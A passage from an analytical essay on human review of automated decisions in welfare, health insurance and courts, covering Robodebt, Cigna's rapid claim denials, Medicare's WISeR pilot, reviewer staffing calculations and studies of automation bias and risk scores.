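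When a system is accurate, there is a strong case for letting it make decisions that people can then appeal. The Swedish auditors found that people got decisions faster without higher administrative costs. For parental benefit, costs fell, and the auditors could attribute the fall to automation. People were also treated more equally, because every case went through the same automatic checks. Chaney, the sponsor of the Australian bill, accepts much of this. In a speech covered by The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she argued that automation can free public servants for the complex cases "where judgement and empathy matter the most".

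Automation can also reach people who never apply. The records that Robodebt searched for overpayments could show who qualifies for a benefit but isn't receiving it. Norway pays child benefit automatically to most parents of children born there, so a parent who doesn't know the rules or can't manage the form still gets the money. Requiring an official to approve each payment would delay them all to prevent a few mistakes in the recipients' favour.

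The Swedish evidence on speed is much better than the evidence on accuracy. The three agencies that the auditors examined closely did little to check whether their fully automated decisions were correct, and their manual checks of cases with a high risk of fraud or error were inadequate. A low number of appeals might therefore mean that there were few errors or that few people noticed them. An agency that relies on appeals should have officials decide a random sample of finished cases again from the evidence, since only that would reveal the error rate, e.

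### Matching the form to the decision

Section 35a would have stopped the Australian job-seeker cancellations after 2022, when the penalty became discretionary. It might not have stopped Robodebt, because calculating whether someone was overpaid leaves an official no discretion. Robodebt failed because nobody knew the facts that went into the calculation. Germany's requirement for a specific legal provision would have been a better protection, since the government would have had to ask Parliament for a power that the Cabinet proposal concealed.

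A drafter should therefore treat uncertain facts as a reason to involve a person, just as discretion is. The table applies this principle and the five questions to some ordinary decisions.

| Decision | Considerations that weigh most | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a broadcasting-fee notice | Fixed sum, high volume, easy refund | Automation with appeal |
| Granting parental benefit | High volume, and delay hurts the family | Automation, with sample checks for errors and fraud |
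| Refusing parental benefit | Applicant may have evidence that the records lack | Approval of the adverse decision |
| Claiming a debt from old income records | Uncertain facts, no urgency, evidence hard to find | Approval before any demand for payment |
| Setting an older person's home-care funding | Needs judgement, and health may decline before a correction | Approval beforehand, with power to change the result |
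| Cancelling a job seeker's only income | Discretion, and harm that a refund cannot undo | Ban on the automated decision |

One statute can use all four forms. If a limit on a decision is meant only to prevent errors, the statute can also replace it with a less strict form once samples show that the software is reliable.

### Australia's unfinished reform

Three years after the Royal Commission's report, Australia still has no general law of this kind. In July 2026 the government asked its Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The Attorney-General's department was still consulting in September, and the Kyabram Free Press expected the government not to support Chaney's competing bill while it prepared its own.

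Chaney's bill is meant to carry out the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, make agencies tell people when they had used automation to decide a case, and give those affected a quick route to review. Kate Chaney MP (2026) also proposes a public register of government systems, which the Ombudsman would oversee. Agencies disclose little voluntarily. In January the federal information commissioner's office published a check of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so.

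By July the Senate had passed a bill to make the aged-care algorithm support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not. By contrast, a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that includes exercising a discretion. Section 35a forbids automated systems from exercising discretion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, want the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective oversight and review.

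Chaney's bill comes closer to the graded approach in the table, because it reserves its strictest duties for high-risk decisions. The register might do more than the right to review to prevent another Robodebt, since recipients already had that right and used it successfully without changing the method. But the register would depend on the Ombudsman's office, which the departments misled in 2017. The Royal Commission recommended a statutory duty on agency heads and staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations. Without that duty, an agency could register a system and still conceal the legal advice against it.

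## Calculating whether reviewers can keep up

If a rule requires a person to approve every adverse decision, the agency needs enough staff to review each day's decisions. Anyone who knows the number of cases, the number of reviewers and their hours can calculate whether the agency has enough, without access to the software.

### Cases, minutes and staff

The number of reviewers needed equals the number of cases multiplied by the review time, divided by the working time of one reviewer:

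R = N × t / H

R is the number of reviewers, N the number of cases a day, t the review time per case and H the time one reviewer spends on cases each day. Rearranging the formula gives the time available for each case:

t = R × H / N

Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes 12,000 adverse decisions a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 2,400 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases and the rest on breaks, training and meetings, the agency needs 400 reviewers at work every day. If 15 percent of staff are usually sick or on leave, it has to employ about 470. An agency with only 20 reviewers at work has 120 hours of review time a day, or 36 seconds per case.

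The hardest number to obtain is t. An agency can measure it by timing experienced officials as they decide a sample of cases from the full evidence, with no daily target. But the average can mislead. If nine cases in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 75, the average is 12 minutes, but a reviewer with a target of 30 cases a day who gets several long ones will have to cut those reviews short.

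Reviewers also miss errors. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, then N × e × (1 − c) wrong decisions still go out each day. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, the agency produces 600 wrong outputs a day and sends out 300, or about 75,000 in a working year of 250 days. At 36 seconds per case, reviewers would probably catch far fewer than half.

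This calculation can show that a promise of review is false, but not that the review is good. Twenty reviewers cannot have read 12,000 files, but even 400 reviewers might read them carelessly.

### Why queues grow before an office is full

Four hundred reviewers is a bare minimum, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest textbook model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary widely. The average wait before a review begins is then t × ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. For a 12-minute review, the formula gives these waits:

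| Share of time busy | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | 19 hours 48 minutes |

Going from 90 to 99 percent of capacity adds a tenth to the workload and makes the wait eleven times as long. A reviewer can only catch up after a busy morning in spare time, and at 99 percent a six-hour day has less than four spare minutes. A large team with a shared queue can get closer to full capacity before its waits grow long, but then they rise just as sharply. Beyond full capacity, the backlog keeps growing. With 380 reviewers instead of 400, the agency in the example would fall behind by 600 cases a day and have 36,000 waiting after 60 working days.

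A short-staffed office can let the backlog grow, which makes people wait longer. If a deadline or an impatient superior rules that out, reviewers can examine each case less thoroughly, as Israeli officers reportedly did when they spent 20 seconds on each name. They can also approve cases in batches, such as 50 people with one click. Or the agency can let the system's output take effect unless somebody intervenes in time, an arrangement described as having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop."

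Outsiders notice the backlog much sooner than the other three. An applicant whose decision is late will complain, but a decision that took 36 seconds arrives on time and looks the same as one that took 12 minutes.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The catch rate also depends on how often the system is wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People give up each search sooner after a long run of pictures with nothing to find.

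Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans and colleagues mixed 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent.

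Checking a benefits file is a different task from searching a picture, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But a reviewer who has just agreed with 99 correct recommendations has a similar reason to stop looking, in addition to any automation bias.

Suppose the agency improves its software until only 1 percent of outputs are wrong, and the catch rate falls from 50 to 30 percent as a result. The agency then sends out 84 wrong decisions a day instead of 300. The reviewers, who work a combined 2,400 hours a day, now correct 36 errors a day instead of 300, or one for every 67 hours of work instead of one for every 8. A finance ministry will eventually ask whether the agency still needs all 400 reviewers, which is a fair question if the limit exists only to prevent errors.

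### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to report how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusal without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

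At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took 100 hours, which is less than half of one doctor's working time over the two months. At 12 minutes each, the reviews would have taken 60,000 hours and occupied about 250 doctors over that period.

The conclusion holds without the 1.2-second figure. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked about 40 six-hour days and did nothing else, she had at most about seven seconds per claim. An inspector could do this calculation with a count of decisions per reviewer, which Cigna already kept in monthly scorecards.

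Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but gave ProPublica no further details. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that PxDx is not AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to the company, most claims in the process are paid automatically, and the refusals amount to less than 1 percent of all its claims. It also said that refusals come after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients owe nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. These points make each refusal less serious, but they are not evidence that the doctors spent longer on it.

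Cigna's costs help explain the speed of its reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the refusals would save money only if doctors barely looked at them. Having a doctor sign each refusal hides that the decision is automated. An insurer in this position could instead pay the claims, as Cigna had done before, or ask regulators for permission to refuse them automatically.

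Appeals could not correct much either. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so at that rate at least 95 percent of any wrong refusals would stand. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test itself had found one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Two other Cigna members sued in California, arguing, according to The Hospitalist, that the company broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

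### WISeR's reviewers and their pay

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, has traditionally let doctors provide most treatments without asking first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began WISeR, a six-year trial of prior authorisation (approval before treatment). It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in six states. A private technology company handles the requests in each state.

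CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets software approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A doctor who does not request approval before treating a patient faces a review before Medicare pays. This design reduces N because clinicians need to review only the requests the software does not approve. CMS also planned to exempt doctors whose requests are approved at least 90 percent of the time, which would reduce N further.

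The payment arrangements are more worrying. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), CMS pays Medicare's usual contractors for the cost of their reviews. But a WISeR contractor bears the cost of its reviews and receives a share of what Medicare saves when a refusal stands. CMS takes the payment back after a successful appeal and reduces it for inaccurate or late decisions. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that contractors have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they are paid only once per patient and service but bear the cost of every resubmission.

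That is an incentive, but probably a weak one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. The records show that poor quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a contractor earns $200 for a refusal that stands and pays $30 for 12 minutes of a clinician's time. The contractor loses $30 if the clinician approves the request, but receives $180, after the maximum quality reduction, if the clinician wrongly refuses it. Even if one wrong refusal in ten is later overturned, the contractor gains an average of $132 per wrong refusal after paying for the clinician's time, before the cost of resubmissions. Under the usual contracts, by contrast, a careful review costs the contractor nothing.

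### WISeR's first figures

The best evidence that WISeR's clinicians do more than sign off on results comes from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures showing that about 62 percent of requests there were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician's review. That means about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved after review. Reviewers who reach a different result in more than half of their cases are not signing off on them in batches. This share is not the software's error rate, though, because some requests may only have lacked a document. The AASM, the professional body for sleep medicine, notes that EFF's lawsuit contrasts the 84 percent with a 92 percent approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. That gap proves little, because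 CMS chose services for WISeR that it considered prone to waste.

The workload also looks manageable. According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If their clinicians approved the same share of the cases they reviewed as clinicians in Texas did, they reviewed about 47,500 requests. Doing that in 60 working days would take about 26 full-time clinicians at 12 minutes per request, or 66 at half an hour. Companies of this kind can hire that many people, so WISeR's reviewers, unlike Cigna's doctors, could have enough time. To check this, an inspector would need to know how many clinicians each contractor employs on the programme and how many hours they work on it.

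The contractors still fell behind. They were supposed to decide within 72 hours, but one request in EFF's records waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. At 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks in all. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start and technical faults, which lengthen a queue just as a shortage of clinicians does.

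About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would deal with the rush by automatically approving all requests until the software was ready. Approval by default did patients no harm because their requests were granted, although Medicare would have paid for any unnecessary treatment. If a system for adverse decisions approved the software's proposals by default, every proposed refusal would take effect.

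Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington State, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Its *WISeR Model* page says that a board-certified physician reviews every refusal. In March CMS wrote to the company about "denial patterns that raise questions", and it later required a corrective action plan because Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Virtix can meet the limit by adding clinicians or by spending less time on each case, and turnaround times alone won't show which it did. CMS also audits whether decisions are correct, and those audit results matter more than the turnaround times.

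CMS had not published comprehensive figures by June, when 31 House Democrats complained about this in a letter quoted in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) asks for the spread of decision times, the share of requests refused and the appeal rate in each state. Without the appeal figures, the nearest comparison is Medicare Advantage. Its patients rarely appeal, but insurers overturn 67 percent of the refusals that are appealed, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 67 percent cannot be applied to all refusals.

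WISeR reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20 percent, while untargeted services did not change significantly. These counts cannot show whether patients avoided useless procedures, went without treatment they needed, or both.

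### Letting AI choose which cases people see

An agency with 20 reviewers might argue that they don't need to see every case. Many systems give each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. The agency could let high-scoring outputs take effect and send reviewers only the low-scoring ones. At 12 minutes per case, 20 reviewers can handle 600 cases a day, which is exactly the number of errors the software makes each day in the example. If the confidence scores were perfect, the reviewers would see every error and no correct outputs.

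The table compares this plan with other uses of the same 20 reviewers. The assumed catch rates are 10 percent of the errors in the reviewed cases at 36 seconds per case, 50 percent at 12 minutes, and 80 percent at 12 minutes when errors are common in those cases.

| Cases that people review | Errors among them | Errors caught | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,000, at 36 seconds each | 600 | 60 | 540 |
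| 600 chosen at random | 30 | 15 | 585 |
| 600 least confident, with good scores | 360 | 288 | 312 |
| 600 least confident, with poor scores | 120 | 96 | 504 |

With good scores, 20 reviewers do almost as well as 400 who check every case and miss 300 errors. Sorting also makes errors common among the cases reviewers see, which gives them a reason to keep looking. For an agency that will never get 400 reviewers, sorting is much better than spending 36 seconds on every case.

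The result depends on whether wrong outputs tend to get low scores. The scores should also be calibrated, so that a system reporting 95 percent confidence is right about 95 percent of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the confidence scores of the networks they tested were often higher than their accuracy justified, and that a simple adjustment based on past cases with known answers corrected most of the difference. The adjustment works only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a system can give wrong outputs high scores after a change in the law or an influx of applicants unlike earlier ones.

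Some errors would not lower the confidence score even then, because it estimates whether the system has done its task correctly, not whether the agency has set it the right task. When PxDx refused van Terheyden's claim, the mismatch between the codes was certain, and the mistake was to treat it as proof that he didn't need the test. Robodebt's software likewise divided a year's pay by 26 correctly.

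An agency that sorts cases should therefore also review a random sample of the confident outputs. In the version with good scores, 240 errors remain among the 11,400 unreviewed cases, or about 2 percent. If reviewers used 60 of their 600 daily reviews for a random sample of those cases, they would see about 25 errors in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to make a rough estimate of the error rate and perhaps to find a pattern in the errors.

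Sorting also changes the legal position. The 11,400 cases that people never see are automated decisions under any of the tests in use, so sorting would break a rule that requires a person to approve each adverse decision, even if it produced fewer errors. WISeR avoids this problem by sorting by outcome, so a refusal goes to a clinician however confident the software is. A drafter who wants to allow sorting by confidence has to authorise automated decisions openly and set the error rate at which the permission ends.

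## What people do when they check a machine's recommendation

The staffing calculations for the hypothetical benefits agency assumed that its reviewers catch between 10 and 80 percent of wrong outputs. Researchers who measured how people respond to a machine's recommendations have found several kinds of failure. Some reviewers follow a wrong recommendation despite contradicting evidence (automation bias), and others reject a right one (algorithm aversion). Reviewers may also follow recommendations selectively, for instance by softening harsh ones for some ethnic groups but not for others. Correcting one failure can worsen another, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will probably catch more wrong outputs but also reject more right ones.

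### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers are more prone to automation bias than other people. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds each.

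In most rounds, the cadets then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the instructions described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. For comparison, they used data from a 2022 survey that included the same experiment in nine countries, selecting the 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

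Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper reports 14 versus 23 percent in its tables but 6.5 versus 11.6 percent in its text, and does not explain the discrepancy. In the text's figures, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public's rate hardly differed. Neither group responded much more to the AI than to the human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

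The researchers measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9 percent, but the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

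The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. They describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and count 516 of them for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, so only about 519 rounds had any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's answer matched the cadet's. If so, a cadet who was right, saw a matching answer and kept it would count as having rejected right advice. This affects the result on wrong advice less, because that result counts only people who changed their answers.

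The cadets' advantage may have little to do with military training, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the connection. The cadets took the test three years after the public and volunteered in return for a small course credit. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public.

The advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a deployed system's should be. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has used a reliable system for months may therefore be more likely than the cadets were to follow advice when it is wrong.

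The comparison group comes from an older but much larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults and scored their familiarity, knowledge and experience of AI. They estimated that people with the least background switched their answers in response to AI advice 20 percent of the time, people with a moderate amount 25 percent, and people with the most 16 percent. They interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. However, the drop at the upper end is based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored in about the bottom third of the scale. Switching also includes people who corrected a wrong answer, so it isn't always a mistake.

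The newer study supports this curve only in part. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often. But once the researchers controlled for whether a participant was a cadet, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two experiments therefore offer little evidence that a short course about AI would make an agency's reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice.

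### What time pressure and language models change

The aircraft experiments do not show what time pressure does by itself. Across the nine countries, people switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came after the easier ones. Any of these differences could explain the increase.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey varied the time limit in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). Volunteers had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to search each luggage X-ray. In tests where the software's advice came before the search, the shorter limit made people less accurate, with or without the advice. In tests where the advice came after the search, it made up for the accuracy lost to the shorter limit. In both cases, people using the software mostly did worse than the software alone. Less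 time therefore weakens the human check even if it does not make people trust the machine more.

Language models raise a different difficulty because their mistakes often come with a plausible explanation. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice, and their diagnostic accuracy was about 85 percent. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and their accuracy was about 73 percent. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI critically, and they had minutes rather than seconds for each case.

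The trial was small and used written cases, but it is closer to a benefits official's work than the aircraft task is, because the doctors had to judge an argument as well as a label. It suggests that reviewers can still miss a well-written mistake when they have enough time and some training, which rules on human review usually call for.

### Professionals who oversee hiring and lending software

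Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. These applicants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, then decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers trained software to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

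Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair version's recommendations, and a third saw the generic version's. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both versions to the same limited extent. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the software, whichever version they had. This comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants, but it suggests that the professionals disregarded useful advice.

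The generic version still changed whom they chose. Professionals slightly favoured women when they had no software, no longer did so with the fair version, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic version. Reviewers can therefore reject much of the advice they receive and still pass on its bias, because a small push in the same direction affects the total even if it changes few individual choices. A high override rate would not reveal this bias, though an inspector might take it as a sign of independent review.

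EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for people doing their ordinary work, but it did not test a dedicated check for discrimination. The professionals earned money for picking good performers but not for being fair. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

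The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, but no more strongly with software than without it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for a more specific pattern they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found it among members of the Dutch public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, but not among Dutch civil servants. They found automation bias in neither group. They suspected that a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more careful, so the result for civil servants may not hold at other times or in other countries.

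Judges in real courts show signs of following recommendations selectively. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. It describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from the score's recommendation. When they did, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. This is a correlation, and judges may have known things that the researchers did not, but publishing only a court's override rate would not reveal the pattern.

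In most ordinary decisions, nobody can say for certain that a reviewer made a mistake. The experimenters could, because they knew which aircraft were hostile and which applicants were good at arithmetic. But an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and people disagree about what a fair choice would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is hard to prove automation bias changed a result when nobody knows what the unbiased result would have been, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

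### Risk scores in Dane County

Early laboratory studies of risk scores used members of the public. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's score predicted defendants' behaviour better than people who did not, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that year, participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this and later research that such scores have had at most modest effects on judges too. In Virginia, the effect of the recommendations shrank over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges had developed automation bias.

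The best test is a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). This widely used score estimates the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime before trial, based on their age, criminal history and current charge. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court's officers saw the score and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. At each hearing, the officer decided whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail.

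Seeing the score changed some of the officers' decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, officers released 45 percent without cash bail when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. There was no significant difference in new criminal activity, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Of the people whose officers saw the score, 28 percent were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent of the others.

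A second team (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial to find out whether decisions were best when based on the officer's judgment alone, the score alone, or both. This is difficult because nobody knows how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. The team used the trial's random assignment to get round this problem.

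Suppose that each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, 800 of whom would behave well if released. Officers with the score release 600 of those 800 and wrongly demand bail from the other 200. Officers without it release 580 and wrongly demand bail from 220. Researchers can't observe how many people would behave well if released, but random assignment makes that number roughly equal in both halves. They can therefore count the 20 additional people who went free and behaved well as 20 fewer mistakes. They can directly observe the opposite mistake, which is releasing someone who then misbehaves.

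The table shows how often the officers agreed with the recommendation. In the group without the score, the researchers calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the officers.

| Officer's decision | Without seeing the score | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score made officers agree with it slightly more often but did not make them more accurate. The score alone did significantly worse than the officers at predicting missed hearings and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. The researchers also tried a language model in place of the officer, and it also did worse than the officers. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

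In Dane County, officers who overrode the recommendation were generally right to do so, partly because the score was weak. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. They also estimated that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested, so even a perfect score could have achieved little. Their analysis treats a needless demand for bail and a mistaken release as equally bad, and a court more worried about crime might judge the score less harshly.

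### When overriding makes decisions worse

The calculations for the benefits agency counted the wrong outputs that reviewers correct, but left out the right outputs that they spoil. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the share of right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones, then the share of final decisions that are wrong is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

If a machine's error rate is e, and reviewers catch a share c of its wrong outputs but spoil a share f of its right ones, review improves accuracy only when e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f. With enough time, the agency's reviewers caught 300 of its 600 wrong outputs a day. If they also spoil 3 percent of the 11,400 right ones, they add 342 mistakes a day, and the agency would have made fewer errors without review.

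As software improves, reviewers can make fewer errors of their own before they do more harm than good. When only 1 percent of the agency's outputs were wrong, its reviewers corrected 36 mistakes a day. Their review would do more harm than good if they changed more than about 0.3 percent of the right outputs to wrong ones. Few people are that consistent, which is the strongest argument against requiring human review of accurate software.

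Vaccaro and colleagues pooled over a hundred experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. By that measure, the combination did worse in decision tasks and better in creative ones. Working together lowered performance below the AI's own level when the AI was better than the people, but improved on the people's own performance when they were better than the AI. Because the comparison is with the better of the two, a person with good software can do worse than the software and still much better than a person without it. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. For a legislature choosing between review and full automation, however, the comparison with the software alone is the right one.

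Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar in the courts in 2018. They simulated bail decisions by an algorithm and estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more crime. The judges had released defendants with a 75 percent risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. These results come from a simulation, but the researchers took care over the cases whose outcomes nobody could observe. A 2024 study by Rambachan, using the same data, qualifies the findings. It estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such mistakes improved the results, but replacing them everywhere had no clear benefit.

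In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of the judges in their sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample contained only 62 judges, so the successful group was tiny. The better judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances that the algorithm had not considered. The weaker ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address predicted little.

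These findings and those from Dane County can both be right. Overrides help when the reviewer knows something relevant that the software does not, or when the software is poor. They do harm when the software is good and the reviewer reacts to something irrelevant. Most risk scores in American courts are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite values between 0.64 and 0.73 for pretrial scores, on a common measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Overriding such a score does little harm, but overriding a system that is right 99 times in 100 might do a lot.

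Accuracy is also only one purpose of an adverse-decision rule. Under some rules, an official may cancel a benefit cut that the software proposed but may not impose one that it didn't. A mistaken override then costs the treasury some money, while a mistaken approval may leave a family unable to pay its rent. A legislature can reasonably accept several mistaken overrides to prevent one mistaken approval. It cannot make the same argument where an override harms somebody, as when a judge jails a defendant whose score favored release.

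### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

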